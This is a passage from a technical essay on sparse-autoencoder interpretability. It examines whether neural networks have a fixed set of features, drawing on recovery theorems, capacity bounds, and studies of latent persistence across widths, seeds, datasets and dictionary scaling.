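i ≤ ((a − 1)/C)^(1/a) × m^(1−1/a)

So the number of guaranteed features grows in proportion to m^(1−1/a). For a = 2, it grows as the square root of the width. The table leaves out the constant factor, so its rows show how the guaranteed number grows and are not forecasts.

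| Exponent a | Width 512 | Width 16,384 | Width 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 | 25 | 51 |
| 2 | 23 | 128 | 362 |
| 3 | 64 | 645 | 2,580 |

At a = 2, widening the dictionary 256-fold yields 16 times as many guaranteed features, but their share of the dictionary falls from about 4% to 0.3%.

A power law this steep can only describe the rarer features. No prevalence can exceed 1, so if the law with a = 2 held from the most common feature onward, the prevalences would add up to at most 1.64. An input would then have fewer than two active features on average, whereas the dictionaries in the paper use between 32 and 128 active latents.

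At a = 1, the tail no longer shrinks quickly, and T(m) is proportional to the natural logarithm of M/m. The theorem then covers only ranks up to

i ≤ 1 / (C · ln(M/m))

Suppose the network has a million features and C = 1, which is generous. A dictionary of width 131,072 then has no guaranteed features. A width of 500,000 guarantees one, 900,000 guarantees nine, and 990,000 guarantees 99. The theorem therefore guarantees very few features until the dictionary is almost as large as the whole set. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. Features may not follow the same law, but if they do, Theorem 2 guarantees very little.

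The constant C is a bigger problem. The proof derives it from K, γ, ρ and the limits on the strengths. For K = 8 and the most favorable values of everything else, its steps give a C above 10¹⁹⁰. If a dictionary leaves out any part of a realistic set, no feature can be that much more prevalent than the dictionary's tail. As proved, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing at widths anyone could train. Its value lies in showing which features should come first and how their number should grow.

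Dictionaries may do far better in practice than the proof guarantees. Peng and colleagues trained them on artificial data with 4,096 known features in 512 dimensions, eight of them active at a time. In one setting with an exponent of 1.6, the formula without its constant would guarantee fewer than 20 features at width 2,048. Yet over 90% of the latents at each width had a match in every wider dictionary, judged by their activity. The researchers suggest the bound is loose partly because it applies to any dictionary with a low enough error and doesn't use the structure of the best ones.

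### Three predictions

From these results they derive three predictions about real dictionaries:

- Persistence across widths. Many latents in a narrow dictionary should have a match in every wider dictionary trained on the same data. These should be the most prevalent features, because T(m) shrinks as m grows and a feature that meets the condition at one width also meets it at every larger one.
- Overlap across training data. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are prevalent in both.
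- The return of parent features. A broad latent that disappears when the dictionary is widened should come back at a large enough width, alongside the narrower ones. This follows from a version of Theorem 2 for features that form hierarchies.

An earlier version of the work, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, also predicted that dictionaries trained on different embedding models would share features. That prediction needs a further assumption, because Theorem 2 concerns a single network. Two networks could each have a fixed set of features and share none of them. To predict overlap, we would have to assume that both networks use the same z(x) and differ only in the directions they assign to the features.

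The theorems do not establish the "many" in these predictions. Theorem 2 guarantees nothing at practical widths, so an experiment that found no persistent latents would not contradict it, but would count against the more optimistic expectation that real networks behave like the simulations. The researchers' tests did find substantial persistence and overlap, though a bias in the training method could also produce such matches.

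### What the theorems assume

The existence of the fixed set remains an assumption of the postulate. Theorem 1 shows only that a sufficiently varied sparse description, if one exists, has no efficient alternative. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could even be taken as evidence against the postulate, given how much dictionaries vary between training runs. Under the postulate, f(x) is also exactly a sparse sum, but real dictionaries leave some of the activation unexplained. A defender of the postulate can attribute this error to missing features, but it could also come from structure that has no sparse description.

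Both theorems also depend on the sparsity. Theorem 2 covers only dictionaries with k equal to K, the true number of active features per input, which is unknown in practice. The simulations suggest that k need not equal K exactly, but setting it far too low sharply reduced the share of latents whose activity matched across widths. The theorem also assumes that K is the same for every input, but in a real network it might differ greatly between a short greeting and a dense legal paragraph.

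The least realistic assumption may be that features vary freely. With 4,096 features and eight active at a time, there are about 2 × 10²⁴ possible sets, and richness requires inputs for all of them. No language model with a limited input length can strictly meet this condition, because it has only finitely many possible inputs and therefore finitely many points in each cloud. We could treat the condition as a harmless idealization if the features combined in very many ways. Garfinkle and Hillar's relaxed conditions give some reason to think a theorem could still hold with far fewer combinations.

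But language also has strict dependencies. A text about hash browns is always about food, so a feature for hash browns would never be active without one for food. If two features always occur together, more data from the same source cannot separate them. If only one implies the other, as with hash browns and food, their directions are still not unique, and the hierarchical version of the theorem guarantees only that, for each feature, some latent is active on nearly the same inputs.

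### How many features fit

A different argument for a fixed set is that a layer has a limited number of dimensions, so perhaps it can only hold a limited number of features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) works out how large that number can be.

They distinguish two claims that researchers had often treated as one. A network represents features linearly if its activation vector is a weighted sum of the features' directions, as in the postulate. The features are linearly accessible if each also has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation vector gives the feature's strength to within some error ε. Accessibility matters because it lets the next layer pick out a feature in one step.

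If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions d proportional to K log(M/K) is enough. This is a classical result in compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements. Garg and colleagues proved that linear access requires more dimensions. In that case, d must be at least of order (K²/log K) log(M/K), and order K² log M is enough.

The factor of K² comes from a construction that gives every feature a random direction and uses the same direction as its probe. Each probe also picks up a little of every other active feature. With K features active, this interference stays below ε in total if each pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/K. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow with K²/ε². The factor of log M keeps even the largest overlap below ε/K.

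For example, suppose eight features are active at a time and we accept an error of half a feature's full strength. The construction then fits a million features into about 14,500 dimensions, and each further 2,400 dimensions multiplies the number of features by ten. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But if the number of dimensions d, the number of active features K and the error ε are fixed, the lower bound on d also limits the total number of features M.

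We can't infer from this ceiling how many features a network has. It also applies to any list of features we choose. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the input text, which can exist independently of any model. The six-entry and nine-entry dictionaries for colors and shapes could both fit well below the ceiling, and it gives no reason to prefer either.

The bound also doesn't determine the features' directions. Garg and colleagues constructed an arrangement by adding one large vector to every feature's direction and another, nearly at right angles to the first, to every probe. All the features then have almost the same direction, as do all the probes, and each feature is nearly at right angles to its own probe. The probes still recover every strength accurately, with a number of dimensions of the same order as before. Such arrangements are impossible if all the vectors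 must have a length close to 1, but good access to the features does not imply that restriction.

Shi and colleagues point out that an analyst may be able to decode feature values without being able to identify the dictionary that generated them. They also note that a limited number of dimensions doesn't limit the information they can carry unless we specify the precision. A single number between −1 and 1 could carry unlimited information if a network could read it exactly. If the network can distinguish only steps of 0.01, the number can carry at most 201 different messages.

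Limited precision makes the number of features finite but does not determine which features belong to the set. If a network stores a compass heading and can distinguish directions only to the nearest degree, we can describe the heading with 360 one-degree slices. We could start the first slice at due north or half a degree east of it. The two resulting sets are equally precise but have no slices in common.

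## Checking whether the same features recur across widths, runs and data

If a network has a definite set of features, two dictionaries trained on it should have many latents in common. But the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one need not correspond to latent 500 in another. Researchers first have to choose a rule for matching latents, and that choice can change how much overlap they find.

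### Matching latents between two dictionaries

Most comparisons use the cosine similarity of two latents' directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers can instead run both dictionaries on the same inputs and correlate the latents' activations. They need this method when the dictionaries come from different networks, because directions in different networks' activation spaces can't be compared directly. With either method, they count a pair as a match if its similarity reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.7.

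A cosine of 0.7 almost never arises by chance. In 3,072 dimensions, the closest of 131,072 random directions to any given direction would typically have a cosine below 0.1 with it. Trained dictionaries are not random, but in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two trained dictionaries, which preserves the angles within it. No pair of directions across the two dictionaries then reached 0.7.

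A match can still join two different things. Suppose a narrow dictionary has a latent for "blue" along (1, 0) and one for "square" along (0, 1). A wider dictionary has a latent close to "blue" along (0.98, 0.20) and a composite latent for "blue square" along (0.71, 0.71). The cosines are:

| Narrow dictionary | Latent close to "blue" | "Blue square" |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| "Square" | 0.20 | 0.71 |

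At a threshold of 0.7, we can pair "blue" with the latent close to it and "square" with "blue square", so both narrow latents have a match. At 0.75, only "blue" has one. Exclusive matching is a stricter rule that counts a pair only if neither latent has another possible partner above the threshold. At 0.7, it accepts no pairs, because "blue square" is above the threshold with both narrow latents.

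An equal mixture of two features at right angles therefore just passes the usual threshold for matching either one. Correlating activations is a stricter test in this case. If three colors and three shapes are equally common and independent, "square" is active on a third of the inputs and "blue square" on a ninth. If each latent is always either fully on or fully off, their correlation is only 0.5.

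Many studies also require one-to-one matching, so that one wide latent can't match several narrow ones. This requirement seems to matter less in practice, since Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found almost the same set of matched latents with and without it. Some researchers add a condition on the encoder. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the share of latents with a cosine above 0.7 and the share that also pass a one-to-one match on their encoder weights.

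### Moving latents from a wide dictionary to a narrow one

Leask and colleagues tested whether the unmatched latents in a wide dictionary carry information that a narrow one lacks, which matching does not show. Using a method they call SAE stitching, they copied latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the new latent supplies missing information, but if it rises, the narrow dictionary already covered that part of the activation and the stitched dictionary now adds it twice.

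Testing every combination of latents in their eight GPT-2 dictionaries and two Gemma 2 dictionaries would have taken far too long, so they classified latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the narrower dictionary. Latents below a threshold were called novel latents, and those above it reconstruction latents. For GPT-2, a threshold of 0.7 predicted well whether adding a latent would help. They had to lower it to 0.4 for Gemma, so a cosine similarity of 0.7 does not mean the same thing in every network.

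One novel latent in the 1,536-entry GPT-2 dictionary responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the 768-entry dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where this latent is active, the squared error rises by 0.59 in the narrow dictionary and by 0.29 in the wider one. The wider dictionary's error is 18% lower than the narrow one's. Adding all the novel latents to the narrow dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, so they account for roughly half of the improvement.

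Reconstruction latents have to replace existing latents, so Leask and colleagues linked each one to every similar latent in the narrow dictionary and swapped whole linked groups. The swaps nearly always reduced the number of active latents. Their effect on the error is less clear. Leask and colleagues report that the swaps lowered it on average as they moved step by step from 768 to 12,288 latents, but also that swapping generally increased it. The main benefit of reconstruction latents seems to be that they describe roughly the same content more sparsely.

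Novel latents are consistent with both readings. On the fixed-set reading, the narrow dictionary had too few latents to include one for "make sure". On the interest-relative reading, a finer description naturally contains distinctions that a coarser one leaves out, and its lower error does not make it the best description for every purpose.

A latent can be labelled "novel" without being a single feature. An equal mixture of three features at right angles has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel under the rule for GPT-2 even if the narrow dictionary contained all three. Adding such a mixture would usually raise the error, so the fall in error suggests that most novel latents are not mixtures of this kind. But a latent can lower the error just by pointing toward part of what the narrow dictionary missed. To tell the readings apart, we need to know what happens to the latents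 that the narrow dictionary already had.

### Persistence across nine widths

Peng and colleagues followed latents through nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained the dictionaries on about 90 million texts. They matched the latents in each dictionary one-to-one with those in every wider dictionary, at a threshold of 0.7, and counted a latent as persistent if it had a match in all of them.

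At width 4,096, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% of those for Nemotron had a match in all five wider dictionaries. Matching by correlation of activations instead gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

The activation figures are more informative than the cosine figures. Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a broad latent splits into features with very similar directions. If so, one of the narrow replacements could easily have a cosine above 0.7 with the original, even though the original had split. A replacement that is active on only a small part of the original's inputs would usually fail the activation test. About 60% or more of the latents passed that test through a 32-fold increase in width, so latents in these models don't usually split permanently. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the search for correlated pairs examined only a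 limited number of candidates per latent.

The researchers also compared how often latents are active at each width. Wider dictionaries had about as many common latents as narrow ones, but many more rare ones. K-means, a standard method that sorts the texts into a chosen number of groups, instead produced smaller groups as that number increased.

Persistence depends partly on the sparsity setting. Peng and colleagues used 32 active latents per text at the narrowest widths and 128 at the widest. When they retrained the 4,096-entry dictionaries with 128, persistence by direction fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron. A lower number may suit a narrow dictionary, which holds fewer features and so should have fewer active on any text. That explanation is reasonable, but the 70% figure still depends on the analyst's choice of setting as well as on the network.

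The biggest limitation is that both networks are embedding models, which produce one vector per text, whereas a layer inside a language model has a vector for each token that the model uses to predict the next token. The base64 and "the" latents that prompted the argument came from a language model layer. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on the residual stream next.

Evidence from other networks is limited. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports that, in the early layers of a transformer trained on molecules, over 80% of the latents in a smaller dictionary matched a latent in a larger one at a strict cosine similarity threshold of 0.9. One-to-one correspondence was lower in other layers, which the paper compares to feature splitting in language models.

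### Changing only the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If two runs use the same network, text and settings but different seeds, any difference between their dictionaries comes from the training process.

Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared runs of this kind in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once on the encoder weights and once on the directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with both cosines at 0.7 or higher. For the small language model Pythia 160M, two dictionaries with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, at a width of about 131,000, the share was 30%.

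Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, each from a separate run, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unshared latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be taken as a universal list of the features a model uses.

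Their dictionaries used the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. The older L1 penalty gives more consistent results. When Leask and colleagues compared L1 dictionaries of the same width for GPT-2, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two designs on GPT-2 at a width of 16,384, with about 60 active latents per token. With L1, 81% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, compared with 52% for TopK. But the L1 dictionaries explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89% for TopK. Stability also doesn't prove accuracy, because a method could make the same mistake in every run.

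Instability would be strong evidence against a fixed set if a good method always recovered such a set when it existed. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this on artificial data built from 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions. Standard TopK dictionaries of the right width disagreed badly across seeds, with an average cosine of 0.61 after matching. The researchers then made three changes:

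- They allowed latents to have negative activations.
- They added a penalty that pushes apart the directions of latents likely to be active together.
- They replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer over several steps.

With all three changes, the average cosine rose to 0.999. The artificial data put the standard design at a disadvantage because about half of the feature strengths were negative, and the design can't represent these without a second latent pointing the opposite way. Allowing negative activations alone raised the average to 0.94. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary dictionaries can differ from run to run even when a fixed set of features exists.

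A dictionary can fail in this way even when its reconstruction error is low. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes dictionaries that reconstructed artificial data almost perfectly but matched, on average, less than 4% of the features used to generate that data at a strict threshold.

The improved design was much less successful on real activations. For Pythia 160M, the average cosine was 0.81 with standard TopK, 0.87 with negative activations allowed, and 0.80 with all three changes, although the last version had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the full design is hard to train on real data. Another possibility is that real activations, unlike the artificial data, are not built from a definite list of directions. The result slightly weakens the case for a fixed set of features, because the full design recovered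 a known set almost perfectly but did not make dictionaries for a real network agree any better.

### Other texts and other models

Changing the training text is a stronger test than changing the seed because it also removes agreement caused by the peculiarities of a single collection. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of width 16,384 on five collections of text. One contained nearly all their texts, two came from dividing the datasets into those built from Wikipedia and the rest, and two came from dividing the datasets at random. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection. Under exclusive matching, the range was 25% to 57%, so ambiguous pairs explain little of the overlap.

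For comparison, the researchers computed principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. At most 15% of these matched between collections, and the median was 1%. So similar texts don't make every method produce similar output. But this is a weak comparison, because a small change in the data can rotate two principal components that account for nearly equal amounts of variation.

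It is more useful to compare the overlap between text collections with the overlap between two runs that use different seeds on the same text. In Peng and colleagues' tests on the Gemini model, two such runs shared 87% of directions at width 4,096 and 54.5% at width 32,768. The figure for width 16,384 is probably in between. The highest overlaps between collections may therefore be not far below what two runs on one collection would give, while the lowest are well below it. The fixed-set reading predicts some loss, since a feature that is common in encyclopedia articles may be rare in other texts.

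The researchers also matched latents between the Gemini and Nemotron models, using activations on the same texts. At width 131,072, they found about 11,000 matches at a threshold of 0.7, or 8% of each dictionary. At 0.5 they found 27,000, or 21%. The matched latents include ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and milkvetch plants.

I wouldn't put much weight on these numbers either way. A low figure doesn't count against a fixed set, since two networks could each have a different one. Matches are only weak evidence for a fixed set, because two models that are good at telling texts apart by topic would both need to represent that a text is about milkvetch, whatever their internal units were. The matches do make it unlikely that these particular latents are accidents of one network or training run.

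### Whether the unshared latents are the rare ones

The mix of stable and unstable results is often explained by saying that each run finds the common features plus a different selection of the rare ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise reports that frequent and clear features tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary. This explanation would fit the idea of a fixed set well, since the most prevalent features also come first in the recovery theorem.

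In embedding models, there is good evidence that more prevalent latents are more likely to persist. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, the persistent latent is more prevalent in about 80% to 92% of pairs containing one persistent and one non-persistent latent, although the relationship is weaker in the narrowest dictionaries. Prevalence predicted at least as well which latents would match across different training texts.

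In language models, the link between how often a latent is active and whether it recurs is weaker. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, a difference too small to call one group common and the other rare. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents had counterparts in all the other runs and the least frequent had none. But between those extremes, many latents without counterparts were active more often than latents that every run shared.

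Lim and colleagues found that frequency predicted stability only weakly in three runs on the small language model Pythia 70M. Given one stable and one unstable latent, frequency alone identified the stable one 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Six statistics together were right 87% of the time, and leaving frequency out of the six made no difference. On GPT-2, frequency alone did no better than guessing. The test excluded latents active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, so frequency may still matter among the rarest latents.

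The best single predictor of stability was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, although the researchers had expected isolated directions to be easier to find again. The matches seem to be genuine, and not just a result of crowded latents always having some neighbor to match. The activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of the second-best candidates had almost none.

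Rarity therefore accounts for much of the variation in embedding models but rather little in the language models where the seed problem was first reported. Some features may also vary between runs because they lie in a region with too few dimensions for an SAE to separate them. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 80 features in general directions and 20 more confined to a single plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, but the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the data contained all 100. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different runs also occupied similar regions of activation space, even when no individual directions matched. But the effective dimension of these regions was about 60% that of the whole space, so the artificial case is at best a simplified picture of a real network.

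Unstable latents also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for their lower frequency, and this still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less. Descriptions of the unstable latents were more likely to mention fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. These results could support the idea of a fixed set, since the runs may agree on most of what the network uses, even though the latents they disagree on aren't simply the rare ones.

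Whether the shared part grows with width depends on whether we measure it as a number of latents or as a fraction of the dictionary. The table gives Peng and colleagues' results for the Gemini model, by direction.

| Width | Matched in a second run of the same width | Matched in every wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

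The number of latents shared between runs rises with each increase in width, but the fraction shared falls. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap between seeds falls as dictionaries get wider. A fixed set of features would produce this pattern if the common features were easy to find and the remaining ones progressively harder. Insufficient training could produce it too, because each latent in a wide dictionary gets fewer examples to learn from. More training reduced the unstable share in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, but that share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

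Recurring across seeds isn't enough to make a latent a member of a fixed set. In the first row of the table, at least 167 of the 512 latents, about a third, recurred in a second run but lacked a match in at least one wider dictionary. These latents are reproducible but depend on the dictionary being narrow. They may be composites that save space, or broad latents that split in wider dictionaries. The two columns are much closer at width 32,768, but a latent there had to match in only two wider dictionaries, compared with eight at width 512.

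### Agreement that comes from the training method

Nearly all of these comparisons are between dictionaries trained with the same loss, so some of the agreement could arise because learning composites such as "blue square" reduces that loss.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, using the same loss, architecture and text. Hardly any latents were stable across seeds, over a wide range of matching thresholds. Automatic descriptions of the latents still often looked plausible, so they would not have revealed this instability. The agreement in trained networks must therefore depend on something those networks have learned. The control doesn't show whether the shared latents are the network's own features or combinations of those features that the loss regularly produces.

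Some of the agreement also comes from training conditions that the runs shared, rather than from the network. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all presented the training data in the same order in every run, which Lim and colleagues think probably made matches easier to find. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection from the same seed. Leask and colleagues took their two Gemma dictionaries from that collection, where matches may be more common than between independent runs because of the shared seed.

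Researchers can also require matched latents to have similar effects, not only similar directions or activity. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a latent in one run changes the network's output in the same way as removing its match in another. In the vision model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed in layer 11 than in layer 6. Passing shows that two latents share more than a direction, but it doesn't rule out that the loss produced the same composite in both runs, because removing that composite would also have the same effect each time.

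## Judging whether the number of features levels off

If a network has a finite set of features, a wide enough dictionary should hold all of them. Beyond that width, extra latents could only stay dead, duplicate existing ones or combine features that the dictionary already has. If the number of distinct features levelled off in this way, that would be evidence for a fixed set, provided that growth didn't stop for some other reason, such as poor training or too little text. How strongly continued growth counts against a fixed set depends on how large the set could be.

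### How much the widest dictionaries cover

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues checked how completely their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered certain families of concepts. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept.

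The model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34-million-latent dictionary, which had about 12 million live latents. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found.

However, a model can know about a borough without having a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. The model could represent the missing boroughs in the same way, so the 60% figure measures a gap in the dictionary and is weak evidence of the size of any underlying set of features.

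"Scaling Monosemanticity" also examined which concepts had their own latent, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). The more common a concept was, the more likely it was to have one. In each of the three dictionaries, the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the widest dictionary, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens will get its own latent only in a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

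This threshold is consistent with wider dictionaries learning a fixed set of features, common ones first and rarer ones later. But a method that sorted tokens into N groups of similar size, regardless of what the network represented, could also give a topic its own group once the topic made up about 1/N of the tokens.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah estimated that the model has at least a hundred times more features than the widest dictionary. That dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighborhoods, but the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections, and there are probably at least a hundred such places per neighborhood. Olah suggested that the rarest features might be impossible to resolve in practice.

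Gao and colleagues went slightly further in the same year. Their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 had about 15 million live latents. Scores on their quality tests generally kept improving as they added latents, with no sign of an endpoint.

Several later studies have extended the evidence to more layers and other kinds of network, but not to greater widths. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analyzed 844 dictionaries, up to about a million latents wide, from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On the outputs of attention layers, the wider dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably. The researchers tentatively attribute this to splitting.

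*ELROND* (2026) counted the latents used at least once in dictionaries trained on 50,000 gradients from an image generator for the concept "monster". As dictionary width grew from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the number used rose from 1,497 to 9,228. Each doubling of width increased that number by 41% to 49%, so it did not level off. The share of latents used fell from 73% to 14%, and the paper concludes that most of the extra width goes unused. That is a good reason to choose a narrow dictionary.

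### A finite set of a billion features

Suppose a network has one billion features, whose prevalence follows Zipf's law. The most common feature is active on every input, the second on half of them, and the feature ranked i on 1/i of them. On average, about 21 features are active on each input.

We also need a rule for which features a dictionary finds. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) derives one for a simple case. It assumes that every feature is either on or off, that the features' directions are at right angles, and that each latent serves only one feature. A dictionary with N latents then has the lowest loss when it gives one latent to each of the N most common features, so it finds N features. This is far more than the recovery theorem guarantees, which is almost none when prevalence falls this slowly.

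The rarest feature the dictionary finds is active on 1/N of inputs, close to the threshold Templeton and colleagues observed. The table compares the set of a billion features with an infinite set.

| Widening the dictionary | New features, set of one billion | New features, unbounded set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 2 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 16 million to 32 million | 16 million | 16 million |
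| 256 million to 512 million | 256 million | 256 million |
| 512 million to 1,024 million | 488 million | 512 million |
| 1,024 million to 2,048 million | 0 | 1,024 million |

(In the unbounded set, prevalence has to fall slightly faster than 1/i, or the average number of active features would be infinite. This doesn't change the counts.)

The two columns are identical for the first nine doublings. A dictionary with 15 million live latents is about six doublings short of a billion, so we would expect the same steady growth whether or not the set was finite. Such a dictionary would hold only 1.5% of the billion features, but these would be the most common ones and would account for about 80% of all feature activations.

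We can therefore learn very little about which reading is right from the lack of an endpoint so far. At most, it is evidence against a small set of features, say a few million, and only if each latent represents a single feature. Latents that represent combinations of features can keep increasing in number after a dictionary has covered every feature. The endpoint would be even further away if common features were continuous quantities that each took up many latents. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, for example, a dictionary with 100 million latents learns only 3 million features.

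Widening dictionaries until the number of features levels off would also take a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues trained their widest dictionary on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 per latent. At that rate, a dictionary with a billion latents would need 2.5 trillion tokens. Computation grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of tokens, so training it would take about 3,900 times as much. People who think the set of features is fixed need another test, because nobody may be able to train a dictionary wide enough to observe the levelling off.

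### An effective number of features

One option is to use a network small enough that researchers know roughly what it has to represent. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) ask whether the number of features keeps growing as dictionaries get wider, the way a coastline's measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. A shorter ruler follows more of the small inlets, so the measured length increases, perhaps without limit.

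They don't count latents directly. For each latent i, they add up its activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives a share pᵢ. From these shares they calculate the entropy H and the effective number of features F:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

F = exp(H)

If four latents have equal shares of the activation, H is ln 4 and F is 4. If one latent has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. In one layer of the small language model Pythia 70M, about 21,000 latents were active at some point, but F was 5,600.

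F rises sharply when common latents split. If every latent splits into two equally active halves that are never active together, F doubles. But adding rare latents barely changes it. If a dictionary has 100 equally active latents and gains another 100 that together account for 1% of the activation, F rises only from 100 to about 106. F could therefore level off while a dictionary was still gaining many rare features, such as the missing London boroughs.

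Bereska and colleagues trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks. In each task, the network must compute whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even, which limits how many meaningful features it could need. They then trained dictionaries with 0.5 to 16 times as many latents as the network had neurons, varying the strength of the L1 penalty.

With a penalty of 0.1 or more, F leveled off as the dictionaries grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising at every width tested. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. The researchers interpret the plateau as reflecting the network's own structure and the continued growth as arbitrary subdivision.

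This interpretation is reasonable for the parity network, where the task gives us an independent reason to expect a small number of features. It is much harder to apply to a language model. To choose a penalty that prevents arbitrary subdivision without hiding real features, we would need to know roughly how many features there are. We also can't reuse the value 0.1, because the effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the activations. Templeton and colleagues used a coefficient of 5, which they say is meaningful only with their way of normalizing activations.

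The L1 penalty can also create an endpoint by itself. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) concludes that splitting goes on forever. A single latent along the sum of two others gives the same reconstruction with a lower L1 penalty, so with enough latents, the best dictionary has a separate one for every direction in which there is data.

Any finite collection of activations has only finitely many directions, so this growth eventually stops. Dorrell shows that another latent can't improve the dictionary once every activation's reconstruction error is at most λ, the strength of the penalty. Activations within λ of the dictionary's constant offset don't need a latent. The width at which growth stops depends on the penalty and the data, and it exists even if the network has no fixed set of features. A plateau at one penalty therefore isn't enough to show that the network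 has such a set. Dorrell's results apply to ideal dictionaries, and trained ones may stop growing much earlier, so these results don't explain why F leveled off for the parity network.

The leveling off would be more convincing if F reached the same value over a wide range of penalties and with several training methods. Bereska and colleagues don't claim that it does. They warn that changing the settings shifts all the counts, and recommend using F to compare networks analyzed in the same way, not as a literal number of features. In tests on 100 toy networks, F correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights, which supports using it for comparisons.

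### A floor under the reconstruction error

Researchers might be able to tell from the reconstruction error that a set of features is running out before they can tell from the number of latents. With the billion Zipf-distributed features, each doubling of the dictionary's width removes the same amount of error until none is left, whereas with an unbounded set of features whose prevalence falls as 1/i^1.05, each doubling removes about 3% less than the one before. To detect this difference, researchers would need to know very precisely how prevalence falls and to separate the error caused by missing features from all other error.

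In practice, the error curves bend the other way and flatten out. Gao and colleagues fitted the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries with a formula of the form

L(n, k) = A(k) × n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

where n is the width and k is the number of active latents. The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second is a floor, the error that would remain at any width if the formula held forever. On a scale where always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1, their formula puts the floor at about 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.18 for k = 128.

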